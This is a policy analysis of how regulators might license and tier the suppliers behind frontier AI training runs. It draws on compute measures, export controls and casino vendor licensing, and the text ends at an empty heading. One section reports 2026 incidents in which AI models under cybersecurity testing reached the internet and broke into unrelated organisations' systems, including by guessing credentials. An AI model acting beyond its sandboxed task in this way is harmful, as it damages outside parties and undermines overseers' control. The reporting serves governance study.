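# Licensing Suppliers to Frontier AI Development: Tiers, Suitability Standards and Risk

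## Who supplies frontier AI training, and what a licence would do

Under a licensing system, a firm needs a regulator's permission before it may trade. For frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), a supplier licence would cover the firms that provide the chips, computing capacity and data-centre services developers use to train their models. During training, tens of thousands of specialised chips process very large amounts of data for weeks or months, adjusting a model's internal numbers until it performs well. Most developers buy or rent at least some of what they need for this, and the firms they buy from have suppliers of their own.

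These suppliers have little in common. A cloud operator has the model on its machines during training, while a memory maker shipped its product months earlier and may not know who has it now. A regulator could hardly impose the same requirements on both. Much of the work of designing a licensing scheme is therefore choosing criteria for sorting suppliers into tiers, and then applying them.

### The chain behind one training run

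When a developer rents a cluster of Nvidia chips to train a model, its nearest supplier is the cloud provider or data-centre operator that installs the machines, keeps them running and charges for their use. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main sources of computing power, and Google and Amazon as Anthropic's. Epoch AI estimates that five firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter. A supplier may also be a developer. xAI, which trains the Grok models, agreed in 2026 to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to Anthropic, a direct competitor, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

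The operator may lease its building, with the cooling and electrical equipment, from a landlord. It also needs a power supplier that can deliver electricity on an industrial scale. Epoch AI estimates that the site at New Carlisle, Indiana, where Amazon houses chips for Anthropic, has a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. A server maker mounts the chips in racks together with ordinary processors, storage and networking gear. It is hard to estimate how few firms control these three steps. The estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, for example, cover the chip but not racks, switches, cooling, power delivery, buildings or land.

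Much better figures are available for the chips themselves. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of total AI computing capacity, and Google's and Amazon's for much of the rest. The seller may be the chip's designer or a reseller.

A packager has to join the parts of such a chip before anyone can sell it. As Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* explains, a leading AI chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed it data, and the packager sets them side by side on a thin piece of silicon. The process is called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC controls essentially all the capacity for it. Outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs) do packaging and testing for the wider chip industry. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM.

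The logic die comes from a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, often to another firm's design. TSMC has about 90% of world production at the most advanced process generations, according to Epoch AI. Its share of contract chipmaking across all generations, including the mature chips that go into televisions and notebooks, was a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), which draws on the market researcher TrendForce. The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) gives Samsung's share on the same measure as 5.9% and that of China's SMIC as 5.4%. The 90% figure is more relevant to a regulator concerned with frontier AI. The fab does its work roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and the packager roughly 8 weeks before.

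Chip designers draw the circuits and usually own no fab. Four of them (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025. The makers of chip-making equipment are at the far end of the chain. The chain is narrowest at extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on a wafer. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* lists one supplier of it in the world, ASML of the Netherlands.

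### Measuring compute

Compute is the processing capacity that a developer uses to train or run a model. Because chips differ in power, Epoch AI often measures compute in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, for example, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, because each performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100. OpenAI had access to roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

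Rules about compute rely on three further measures, two of which have similar names. FLOP counts the arithmetic operations in a whole training run. Grok 4, the largest run for which Epoch AI has a figure, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though data on closed models since early 2025 are thin and larger runs may well exist. FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware performs those operations. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 per second at its rated peak (in an eight-bit number format), so 100,000 H100s can perform 2 × 10^20. At that rate, a run of Grok 4's size would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Real clusters fall short of their rated peak, so the run would take longer.

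The third measure, total processing performance (TPP), comes from US export controls. It multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the operation. For an H100 that is about 2,000 × 8, or 16,000. A chip usually performs half as many operations per second when each is twice as long, so multiplying by bit length gives about the same result whichever format the seller quotes. The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips includes a threshold of 12 million TPP, equal to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). TPP measures hardware, not use, so two identical clusters have the same TPP even if one trains a frontier model and the other recommends videos.

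### What a firm must do before it may trade

People use "licensing" loosely for several kinds of legal duty. These duties differ in how much a firm must do, and whose agreement it needs, before it may start.

| Form | Before it may trade, the firm must | What the regulator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | tell the regulator what it intends to do, and sometimes wait a fixed period | ask questions or step in |
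| Registration | identify itself and its owners on a register | object, or strike the firm off |
| Certification | pass an assessment against a standard, often by a private body | bar uncertified firms, but only where a law makes the certificate compulsory |
| Licence | apply, undergo an investigation and wait for permission | refuse, attach conditions, suspend or revoke |
| Export licence | obtain permission to send particular goods to a particular destination or user | refuse or limit that transfer |

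Official names can be misleading about which form applies. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, allowed certain chip sales under what it called a notified licence exception. The exporter had to give notice and wait 25 days, after which BIS would confirm that it could use the exception and supply a licence number (Mondaq, *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V*, 2024). An exporter that cannot ship until the agency replies is in much the same position as an applicant for a licence. Conversely, *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes as licensing a system closer to registration, in which developers and their supporters must "register with a government body" and then follow certain practices.

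The distinction between a licence to operate and an export licence matters most for suppliers. Export officials decide whether particular goods may go to a particular customer, while a regulator that licenses firms decides whether a firm, given its owners and managers, should be in the business at all. A chip reseller with a fraudulent owner could sell freely at home if only exports needed a licence, but not if the firm itself needed one.

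A hypothetical scheme for AI suppliers could combine several of these forms in three tiers. A full licence would require advance permission, following an investigation of the firm, its owners and its key staff. A limited licence would also require advance permission, but the investigation would be narrower and the firm would have fewer continuing duties. Registration would let a firm trade once it had identified itself, unless the regulator objected, and would require it to keep records.

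### Why license suppliers as well as developers

The best-known version of the general argument for regulating AI through its hardware is in a long 2024 paper by Sastry and eighteen co-authors. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, summarises that argument. Compute is detectable because frontier training needs thousands of chips in buildings that draw a great deal of power. It is excludable because a government can keep a physical object from someone far more easily than data or an algorithm. It is also quantifiable, and a few firms, often just one, dominate each of several key steps in its supply chain. Several of the nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, and Heim, Anderljung and colleagues invite readers to be suspicious for that reason.

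Evidence since then partly supports the claim that outsiders can count the hardware. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute, although Epoch AI had no power to compel answers. Smuggling leaves a further gap. Epoch AI cites an estimate, with wide uncertainty, that over 100,000 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips reached China in 2024 in breach of US controls. A regulator with a legal right to sales records could do better than researchers, but it should not expect a complete inventory.

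The reason to regulate the firms that supply chips, rather than just the chips, is that a supplier can check a developer or turn it away. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, compare compute providers with airlines, which verify passengers' identities and can deny them boarding, and with banks, which must know their customers. They argue that a provider could secure the model against theft, keep records of use, verify what a customer reports and refuse service to one that breaks the rules. From billing and basic technical data, a provider can probably tell large-scale training from other work and estimate how much compute it used. Without access to the developer's code, the provider cannot see what data the developer used or whether it ran a given safety test. Smith adds that rules which apply only when a developer releases a model come too late for some risks,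 since a foreign state could steal the model from a poorly secured cluster during training.

This part of the case works best where supplier and developer are separate firms. Google and Meta mostly own their computing capacity, so the "supplier" that would check or refuse a training run is another department of the same company. Heim and colleagues would extend the duties to internal supply, which would close the legal gap but would not make the department independent of the company.

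The most obvious objection to licensing suppliers is that most AI chips are not used for frontier training. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025; OpenAI's share was about 10% to 15%. These figures include research and running finished models for users, so frontier training used an even smaller share. Compute outside these five developers goes to smaller developers, recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements, and work in fields such as biology and robotics.

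Further up the supply chain, the share of output that goes to AI varies by step. Epoch AI found that the four big AI chip designers consumed nearly all the CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. If frontier developers use under half of the AI chips, their share of advanced logic dies is perhaps 6% at most. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the 12% is a share of one year's production and the developers' share is of an accumulated stock of chips. Chip fabrication is among the most concentrated steps but also among the least specific to frontier AI, so a licence condition that slowed a fab's whole output would mainly affect phones and other electronics.

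This doubt weakens the case for a broad scheme more than the case for a narrow one. Heim and colleagues themselves recommend exempting small-scale and non-AI computing, and limiting customer checks to direct buyers of large amounts of cloud capacity. Shares of compute are also changing. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20% of world compute and their compute grew a third faster than the total, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch AI offers this as a naïve illustration, and it depends on a pace of spending that may not last.

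Two other objections would still apply after such a shift. First, developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability, and some specialised models need little to begin with. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took under 10^23 operations, a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 required. Supplier licences would not cover a dangerous model of that size unless they also covered a great many harmless ones. Second, a regulator that decides who may supply compute holds valuable power, and Heim and colleagues warn of regulatory capture, corruption and leaks of commercial secrets.

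### The rules in force in late 2026

US export controls are the most developed of the rules that already apply to these suppliers, and they sort transactions mainly by the customer's nationality and the destination of the goods. Under the remote-access rule of November 2026, the need for a licence depends on two tests. The first is whether a data centre will give more than 12 million TPP to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another listed country (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The second is whether advanced chips are bound for one of five further countries, including Malaysia and Brazil. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, but it does not measure contribution to frontier training. An American developer that rents 100,000 H100s in Texas for a frontier run meets neither test, while a Chinese firm that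 rents slightly more than 750 of them in a third country meets the first, although a cluster of that size would need over ten years to complete a run like Grok 4's.

It is unclear whether any country also licenses such suppliers for trade within its own borders. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. A duty to report is much weaker than a requirement to get permission before trading.

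## How a supplier's closeness to training relates to risk

A licensing scheme would need some way to sort suppliers by how much harm they could do, which neither the November 2026 remote-access rule nor Malaysia's planned disclosure duty does. The natural candidate is closeness to training, meaning how directly a supplier can see, alter, stop or copy a training run and the model it produces. A cloud operator is very close by this measure, while a maker of lithography machines is very distant.

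Closeness turns out to be a good guide to some risks and a bad guide to others, so it helps to split "risk" into four questions about a supplier:

- Can it see the run, or copy the model's weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts)?
- Can it alter or stop the run?
- How fast could the developer replace it?
- Would anyone notice its error or bad faith?

### How each risk arises

During training, the weights are held in the chips' memory, and the developer's software regularly saves a copy, called a checkpoint, in case the run crashes. Anyone who administers the machines or the storage may be able to copy those files. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a single drive. The developer cannot recall a stolen copy. RAND, a US research organisation, calls the weights an AI developer's crown jewels because a thief who has them can abuse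 the model almost without restraint.

This can happen even when the supplier is honest. In 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government broke into Microsoft's cloud and accessed the official email of senior US officials. The US Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB)'s *Review of the Summer 2023 MEO Intrusion* (2024) warned that an attacker who compromises a cloud provider can quickly reach its customers' data and networks. Physical nearness to the hardware is sometimes enough. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes attackers who measure hardware's power draw or electromagnetic emissions to work out secrets such as encryption keys, and suggests that today's AI hardware has poor defences against such attacks.

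Anyone who controls the electricity, cooling, network or customer's account can easily stop a training run. The developer usually loses the work done since the last checkpoint, plus the time the outage lasts. Altering a run takes deeper access, to the data, code or weights, but the effects could remain in the model after training ends. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists sabotage or poisoning of training runs among the main threats to AI data centres, alongside theft and attacks through hardware and firmware (the software built into a device). A saboteur could also act long before the run. IAPS describes tampering with hardware, cables, cooling or power systems before installation to create a backdoor (a hidden way in).

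How fast a developer could replace a supplier depends on how many rivals sell the same thing, whether they have spare capacity and how much work it takes to switch. A part can be scarce without being technically sophisticated. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a private report predicting longer waits for Chinese-made generators and transformers if China keeps more of them for itself. This is a forecast about a crisis, but every large data centre needs this equipment.

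How easily a failure is noticed depends mostly on the evidence it leaves. A developer notices an outage within minutes. Copying leaves the original in place, so the victim may see nothing wrong, and the logs that would reveal it often belong to the supplier. Tampered hardware is even harder to find. IAPS notes that manufacturers' secrecy about their designs makes AI hardware difficult for independent researchers to study.

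### Five suppliers compared

The table below applies the four questions to five suppliers behind a developer that rents computing capacity. A colocation landlord provides space, power and cooling to firms that bring their own machines. The entries are rough judgements based on how each business works, and a particular contract or building could change them.

| Supplier | See or copy | Alter or stop | Time to replace | Would anyone notice? |
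|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud operator | Yes, unless encryption prevents it | Both, at once | Weeks to many months, depending on spare capacity elsewhere | An outage, at once; copying, perhaps never |
| Colocation landlord | Not directly, but it controls the doors | Can stop a run by cutting power or cooling | Months, or years for a very large site | An outage, at once; an intruder, only if someone checks |
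| Server maker | Only through a backdoor | Only through tampering or bad firmware | Probably months | Ordinary faults, usually; a backdoor, with difficulty |
| Fab | No | Cannot stop chips already delivered; tampering is possible in theory | Years, at the most advanced generations | A shortage, after some months; tampering, with great difficulty |
| Equipment maker | No | No | No other source of extreme-ultraviolet machines | The fab would notice a faulty machine |

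Suppliers lower in the table almost always have less power to see, copy, alter or stop a training run. They also tend to be harder to replace. A developer that lost its cloud operator would have a difficult few months, but one that lost access to TSMC's most advanced chips would have no comparable alternative. The last column follows no clear order, because it depends more on the kind of failure than on the kind of firm.

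Cloud operators are harder to replace than one might expect from the number of providers. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that training a large model required chips in one physical location. To the extent that this still holds, a developer that loses its provider cannot replace it by combining spare machines from a dozen others.

A firm's place in the supply chain can also be a misleading guide to how close it is to training. Nvidia designs chips, which makes it a distant supplier, but it also writes software that runs on those chips in the data centre and operates a small cloud platform. A regulator would have to measure closeness for each activity, because classifying Nvidia simply as a chip designer would miss the parts of its business with the most access.

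### The argument for ranking by closeness

A regulator has most reason to investigate the owners and staff of a supplier that can copy a model's weights, because such a supplier can do irreversible harm. It also gets information early enough to act on it. A cloud provider, for example, can recognise a large training run from usage data, and Heim and colleagues point out that the same data could help investigators link the run to a real customer after an incident. A close supplier can also cut off one customer without affecting the others, which Heim and colleagues consider more precise than controlling chip exports.

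A supplier's access is a reason to distrust it, while its knowledge and power to intervene are separate reasons to enlist its help. A supplier with one of these usually has the others, since an operator that can shut down an unlawful training run can also shut down a lawful one. When xAI rents a data centre to Anthropic, for example, it gains the power to shut down a direct competitor's training runs.

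Closeness to training is a good guide to risk in terms of timing and dual use (the same chips serve both frontier training and harmless work). A cloud operator is present throughout the training run and can probably distinguish it from other uses of the chips, whereas a fab makes the chips months earlier and cannot know how they will be used.

Technology can change how close a supplier is to training. Heim and colleagues hope that, with more research, "confidential computing" will let customers prove facts about their work without revealing sensitive data. An operator that offered it might see much less of a training run but could still stop it. Heim and colleagues also stress that a provider's protections may fail if the developer is careless with its own systems, and licensing the provider would not fix that.

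### The Irregular test incidents

One contractor's mistake in 2026 gave some evidence on whether a small firm close to training can matter more than its size suggests. AI developers hire Irregular, an Israeli security company, to test how well their models can break into computers. Irregular builds practice environments, meant to be sealed off from the internet, in which a model attacks fictional targets. A set-up error let models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google reach the internet, and they entered the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

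Anthropic was the first of the four to say so, on 30 July, followed by OpenAI on 4 August, and Meta confirmed its case on 5 August. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular had "inadvertently allowed" a model onto the internet, where it exploited a weakness in another company's systems. Meta had learned of the breach from Irregular and promised a full account once it had the facts. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) quotes Irregular's reply that this was the same issue Anthropic had disclosed the week before, and that no model had broken out of a sealed environment.

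Google's case took longer to become public. On 18 September the company confirmed that its Gemini model had entered systems at three companies during an Irregular test in May. Google said it detected the incidents in July and informed the companies, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*. Heather Adkins, one of its security executives, said the model mistook the sites for part of the exercise and stopped on its own each time. Google also said it had not needed to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). That description is generous, since the checks came into play after the model had already entered the three companies' systems.

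Irregular does not appear to dispute the blame. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, said on 3 November that human error and time pressure caused the fault, that the isolation controls "were not set up as they were intended", and that the models had not defeated any safeguards. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames 'Error'* also reports his claim that the company fixed the fault within a day. The developers differ in how much blame they accept. Meta pointed to Irregular, while Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular and lists checks that either firm could have made. A US senator did not excuse Meta, the customer. In a letter to the company on 7 August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations unacceptable, asked whether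 Meta's own staff had monitored the tests, and called for federal testing standards.

Outsiders dispute how much Irregular has revealed. In early August the company declined to say whether the problem had affected any other clients, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. It later said it had already told every affected developer, which would include Google. In its published review, Irregular gave no total number of incidents and argued that they were not materially separate. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause does not make several incidents into one, and that no outside reader could check the company's claims.

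The most relevant finding for a regulator is how long the error went unnoticed. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, but the company began looking only on 23 July, prompted by a separate case in which OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. It found that a model had entered real systems in six of 141,006 test runs. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection, and the two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions either. Part of the reason, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, is that the customer depends on the evaluator's infrastructure and often cannot check it.

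Ranking suppliers by how hard they are to replace would have put Irregular near the bottom. Anthropic describes it as one of several evaluation partners, and Lahav considers the repair straightforward. Yet one mistake at Irregular affected four leading developers and at least eight outside organisations or services, if the disclosed victims were all different. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, concludes that this was largely a problem of supplier management, although it had looked like four developers losing control of their models.

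The incidents are weaker evidence about licensing the supply of compute. Irregular sells tests, so a scheme that licensed only suppliers of chips or computing capacity would not cover it. The models were being evaluated rather than trained, and none of the four developers reported stolen weights or a damaged training run. There is also no similar failure by a fab to compare with these incidents. A small firm close to training can clearly do harm out of proportion to its size, but the incidents cannot establish that such a firm matters more than TSMC.

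Outside evaluators raise an awkward question about which companies a scheme should cover. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to give four of them access to material such as checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each assessment requires. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse models during training runs. These evaluators supply no hardware, but they may be closer to training than a landlord or a server maker if closeness is measured by what they can see.

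### Break-ins at hosting firms

Hackers broke into several firms that supply computing services in the autumn of 2026, although no public report connects these breaches to a frontier training run. Fireworks AI, a startup that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches in a month. In the first, hackers used the company's internal credentials to enter customer accounts and in some cases reached datasets and partly built models. In the second, on 24 October, someone broke into an outside cloud provider that hosts Fireworks' servers and gained access to tens of thousands of files, some with customer data, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relies on Bloomberg's reporting. The second breach shows how risk can pass along the supply chain, because it exposed Fireworks' customers through a host with which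 many of them probably had no contract.

Nvidia's cloud platform, Brev, had unauthorised activity between 4 and 20 October, and the intruders may have obtained keys to customers' rented machines. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* reports that Nvidia replaced the keys and said it had found no sign of misuse. The article also cites a count by the security firm Wiz of at least nine platforms for AI developers that had incidents that month. Another security firm, Lava, found that about 300 organisations had left an Nvidia monitoring tool open to the internet on more than 2,000 AI servers. Outsiders could see what hardware an organisation had and how heavily it was used, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline*. On hundreds of the servers, they could also have crashed the tool, leaving the operator unable to see what its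 chips were doing.

The evidence on hardware is much thinner. A ransomware gang claims to have stolen 650 gigabytes of Nvidia's engineering documents and data-centre plans, but Cybernews' *Nvidia hit by hackers* notes that Nvidia has not confirmed it. If the claim is true, a supplier far from training lost information that could help attackers target many sites. There seems to be no confirmed public case from 2025 or 2026 of anyone tampering with AI chips or servers before delivery. This is only mildly reassuring, since tampering is the failure people are least likely to notice.

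### The argument for ranking by irreplaceability

Almost the whole industry depends on TSMC and ASML, yet a regulator that ranked suppliers only by their closeness to training would put both near the bottom of its list. A dishonest cloud operator mainly endangers its own customers, whereas a fab that failed or favoured one developer could affect every developer at once. A flaw or backdoor in a chip design would also reach every buyer. The firms that are hardest to replace are few, so a regulator could in principle license all of them with a small staff.

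Timing weakens this argument. A fab does its work months before the finished chip ships, so deliveries would continue for a while after a stoppage. Chips already in data centres would also keep running, so no training run would stop immediately. Governments would have time to ration chips or find other supplies, though not to build a new fab. The same delay means the fab's operator can tell a regulator little about any particular run, because the chip's eventual user may not yet have decided what to train.

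Dual use further weakens the case for licensing advanced chip fabs as suppliers to frontier AI, because frontier developers probably take only a small share of what such a fab makes. A government may have good reasons to worry about depending on one Taiwanese company, but they are mostly reasons of general industrial policy and would apply even if nobody trained frontier models.

A licensing scheme should take a supplier's irreplaceability into account only if its designers want to protect supply as well as safety. A stolen model may endanger the public, whereas a delayed model is mainly a loss to its developer. People who think AI is advancing too fast might even welcome the delay, but a government that treats its lead in AI as a matter of national security would be far more concerned about it.

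A licence is harder to enforce against a supplier that is hard to replace. The regulator's main threat is to refuse or revoke permission, and nobody would believe a threat to shut down ASML, the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. Most governments could not shut down ASML or TSMC anyway, since ASML is in the Netherlands and TSMC's main operations are in Taiwan.

### Using both

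The best reason to keep both rankings is that they call for different duties. The regulator could use closeness to decide how thoroughly to investigate a firm and its staff before the firm may trade, much as casino regulators pay attention to who has access to the gaming floor. It could use irreplaceability to decide what the firm must do to protect its customers from a stoppage, such as warning them early or treating them even-handedly when supplies are short. A fab would then have heavy continuity duties, but the regulator would have little reason to investigate its technicians as possible thieves of model weights.

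Adding up a supplier's scores for closeness and irreplaceability would lose this information. If a regulator scored each from 0 to 3, a cloud operator with several competitors might score 3 for closeness and 1 for irreplaceability, while a fab might score 0 and 3. Their totals of 4 and 3 would be similar, though the two firms have almost no risks in common.

Inspectors would do most good where the supplier holds the only logs, because outsiders are less likely to notice a failure there. Customers will report a power cut, but they may never learn of a copied checkpoint or an open connection in a test environment. Neither score measures whether outsiders would notice a failure, so the regulator would have to consider this separately when deciding where to send its inspectors.

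The hardest supplier to regulate is one that scores highly on both scales. For example, the operator of a gigawatt data centre can copy or stop its customer's run, and the customer may have no other data centre of that size to move to. The regulator would have good reason to investigate such a firm before construction begins, because revoking its licence after the run has started would also punish the developer.

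## How casinos, banks and nuclear plants sort their suppliers

Since at least 1977, when New Jersey passed its Casino Control Act, casino regulators have investigated suppliers before allowing them to trade. The New Jersey Division of Gaming Enforcement says the aim is to keep organised crime out of the state's casinos. Criminals can get into a casino by selling to it as well as by owning it. But a casino buys from so many firms that a regulator could hardly investigate the laundry as thoroughly as the maker of the slot machines. Casino rules therefore sort suppliers mainly by what they sell. Financial regulators, who have a similar problem with banks' technology suppliers, look at how many institutions depend on a firm. US nuclear rules depend on what would happen if a part failed.

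### Massachusetts

The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *205 CMR 134.00*, as it stood in January 2022, puts firms that regularly supply anything directly related to gambling in its strictest class of supplier, "gaming vendor-primary". This class includes makers and sellers of equipment for the gaming area, firms that repair slot machines, and junket operators, which bring in gamblers on organised trips. It also includes suppliers of any product that can affect how a casino calculates, stores, collects or secures its gaming revenue, so a software firm can fall into this class even if its staff never visit the casino.

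The regulator may move a firm into the middle class, "gaming vendor-secondary", if the firm regularly sells one casino more than $250,000 of goods or services a year, or more than $100,000 in three months. Even a food wholesaler can therefore need a licence. Officials also consider the contract's length and its size relative to the casino's total spending on vendors, whether the firm works on site, and whether another public body already regulates it. A firm moved into this class has 45 days to apply for a licence or ask for reconsideration.

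Most other suppliers are non-gaming vendors, such as builders, linen suppliers, refuse collectors and limousine companies.

| | Primary | Secondary | Non-gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | Sells something directly related to gambling | Sells a lot to one casino | Sells anything else |
| When it may trade | After investigation, or on a temporary licence | Usually trades already, as a registered vendor | On registration |
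| People investigated | Officers, directors who work for the firm, owners of more than 5%, others with substantial responsibility | Officers with operational control, owners of more than 5%, others at the regulator's discretion | The firm; officers give fingerprints only if asked |
| Initial fee | $15,000 | $5,000 | $100 |
| Initial term | 3 years | 3 years | 5 years |

Licences and registrations differ mainly in when the regulator checks the supplier. The regulator registers a non-gaming vendor as soon as its form is complete, and can revoke the registration if an investigation later finds a problem. An applicant for a licence must first prove its suitability by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than ordinary civil cases require. The regulator checks registered vendors, the lightest tier, less than licence applicants, but holds them to much the same standard of honesty.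 The grounds for refusal are almost the same for both, and include a conviction for a felony or for theft, fraud, embezzlement or perjury; false information on the form; a pattern of misconduct that never led to a conviction; and close associates who would not themselves qualify.

Investigations can be slow, so a casino may ask the regulator to give a vendor a temporary licence. In its guide for vendors, the Massachusetts Gaming Commission allows two to four weeks for the background check before a temporary licence, which lasts six months. Once licensed, a vendor must report criminal charges, changes among its key people and large lawsuits within ten days. It must also tell the regulator about any planned change in ownership of more than 5% of the firm.

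Utilities, telecommunications companies, insurers and law firms are exempt from these rules, as are non-gaming suppliers that expect less than $10,000 a year from a casino. Subcontractors need neither a licence nor a registration, but the vendor must name them and officials may ask for their documents.

The state's separate rules for sports betting mention data centres by name. A firm that runs a betting platform or sets odds needs a licence, but a data centre only has to register and pay a $5,000 fee. In an AI scheme, a similar data centre used for frontier training would belong near the top because its operator has access to the model.

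### New Jersey and New York

The statutes in New Jersey and New York also create three classes, but neither has a spending threshold. New Jersey's *Licensing of casino service industry enterprises* (2023) requires a full licence for any vendor whose goods or services "directly relate" to gambling. The second class covers "ancillary" vendors, such as junket operators, landlords of casino property and firms that license their games to casinos. Ancillary vendors may start trading once they have applied, but vendors in the first class must wait for their licence unless the regulator grants a waiver. The third class covers all other vendors, which must register.

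New Jersey charges $5,000 for the first class, $2,000 for the second and nothing for registration. Its licences do not expire, but every five years a licensed firm must show that it and its key people still qualify. A registration lapses if the vendor does no casino business for three years.

New Jersey's regulations show more precisely what "directly relate" means. One criterion in the New Jersey Administrative Code's *Persons Doing Business with Casino Licensees* (2011) is whether a product could affect the outcome of a game or the control of the casino's revenue. The state later applied the same thinking to online gambling. Under the New Jersey Administrative Code's *Casino service industry enterprise license requirements*, a firm needs an ancillary licence if it processes payments and has direct contact with players' accounts, or if it checks players' identity, age or location. This applies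 whatever the firm's contractual relationship with the gambling operator, so subcontractors need a licence too. A telecommunications firm whose service is not specifically designed for online gambling only has to register.

New York copied much of New Jersey's wording. Its *Licensing of vendor enterprises* requires a gaming-related vendor's owners, managers, supervisors and any staff responsible for services to the casino to meet nearly the same standards as a casino's key employees. Licences and registrations last five years, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York State Gaming Commission Proposes Rules on Casino Vendor Licensing* (2015), a law firm's summary of draft regulations.

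That draft also shows how much officials can disagree when they classify suppliers by function. It put refuse haulers, limousine operators and food suppliers in the ancillary class, although New Jersey only registers them. It also put building contractors in that class, although New York's own statute names them among the vendors that register. Hauling a casino's refuse carries much the same risk in both states, so the difference must come from how officials read the word "ancillary".

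Both states let the regulator move a vendor up a class, which guards against misclassification. They also put independent testing laboratories in the strictest class, alongside the makers of the equipment the laboratories test. An AI scheme on that model would require outside evaluators such as Irregular to hold a full licence, however small their contracts.

### Ontario and Saskatchewan

Ontario charges its casino suppliers according to what they do. *Casino Gaming Registration Fees*, published by the province's gambling regulator, AGCO, lists annual fees of C$100,000 per site for a casino operator, C$15,000 for a gaming equipment manufacturer, C$3,000 for a gaming services supplier and C$2,000 for a non-gaming supplier. The regulator may also charge for the cost of an investigation. A manufacturer's annual fee is 7.5 times that of a non-gaming supplier. The gap is wider in Massachusetts,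 where the initial fees, spread over their terms, come to $5,000 a year for a primary vendor and $20 for a non-gaming vendor, a ratio of 250 to 1.

A non-gaming supplier in Ontario may avoid registration if it sells $750,000 or less a year to the province's casinos. AGCO's *Non-gaming-related suppliers* also requires the provincial lottery corporation, a public-sector buyer, to have investigated the firm, and the regulator to be satisfied that the firm would meet the usual standards.

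Saskatchewan sorts suppliers more by access. The provincial regulator, SLGA, exempts non-gaming suppliers from registration unless they fall into one of three groups, according to its *Gaming Supplier Registration*. The first is firms whose staff, such as cleaners, regularly work unescorted in the gaming area or in places closed to the public. The second is firms that influence a casino's layout, such as architects. The third is providers of financial services that no provincial or federal authority already regulates. A small cleaning company may therefore have to register when a large food wholesaler does not.

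Architects are included even though they finish most of their work before the casino opens. Someone who knows where the cameras and counting rooms will go could do harm without entering the finished building. The designer of an AI data centre is in a similar position. Saskatchewan's rule also accepts an escort in place of an investigation, which is easy to arrange for an occasional visitor but impractical for a technician who works in the building every night.

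### Evidence from casinos

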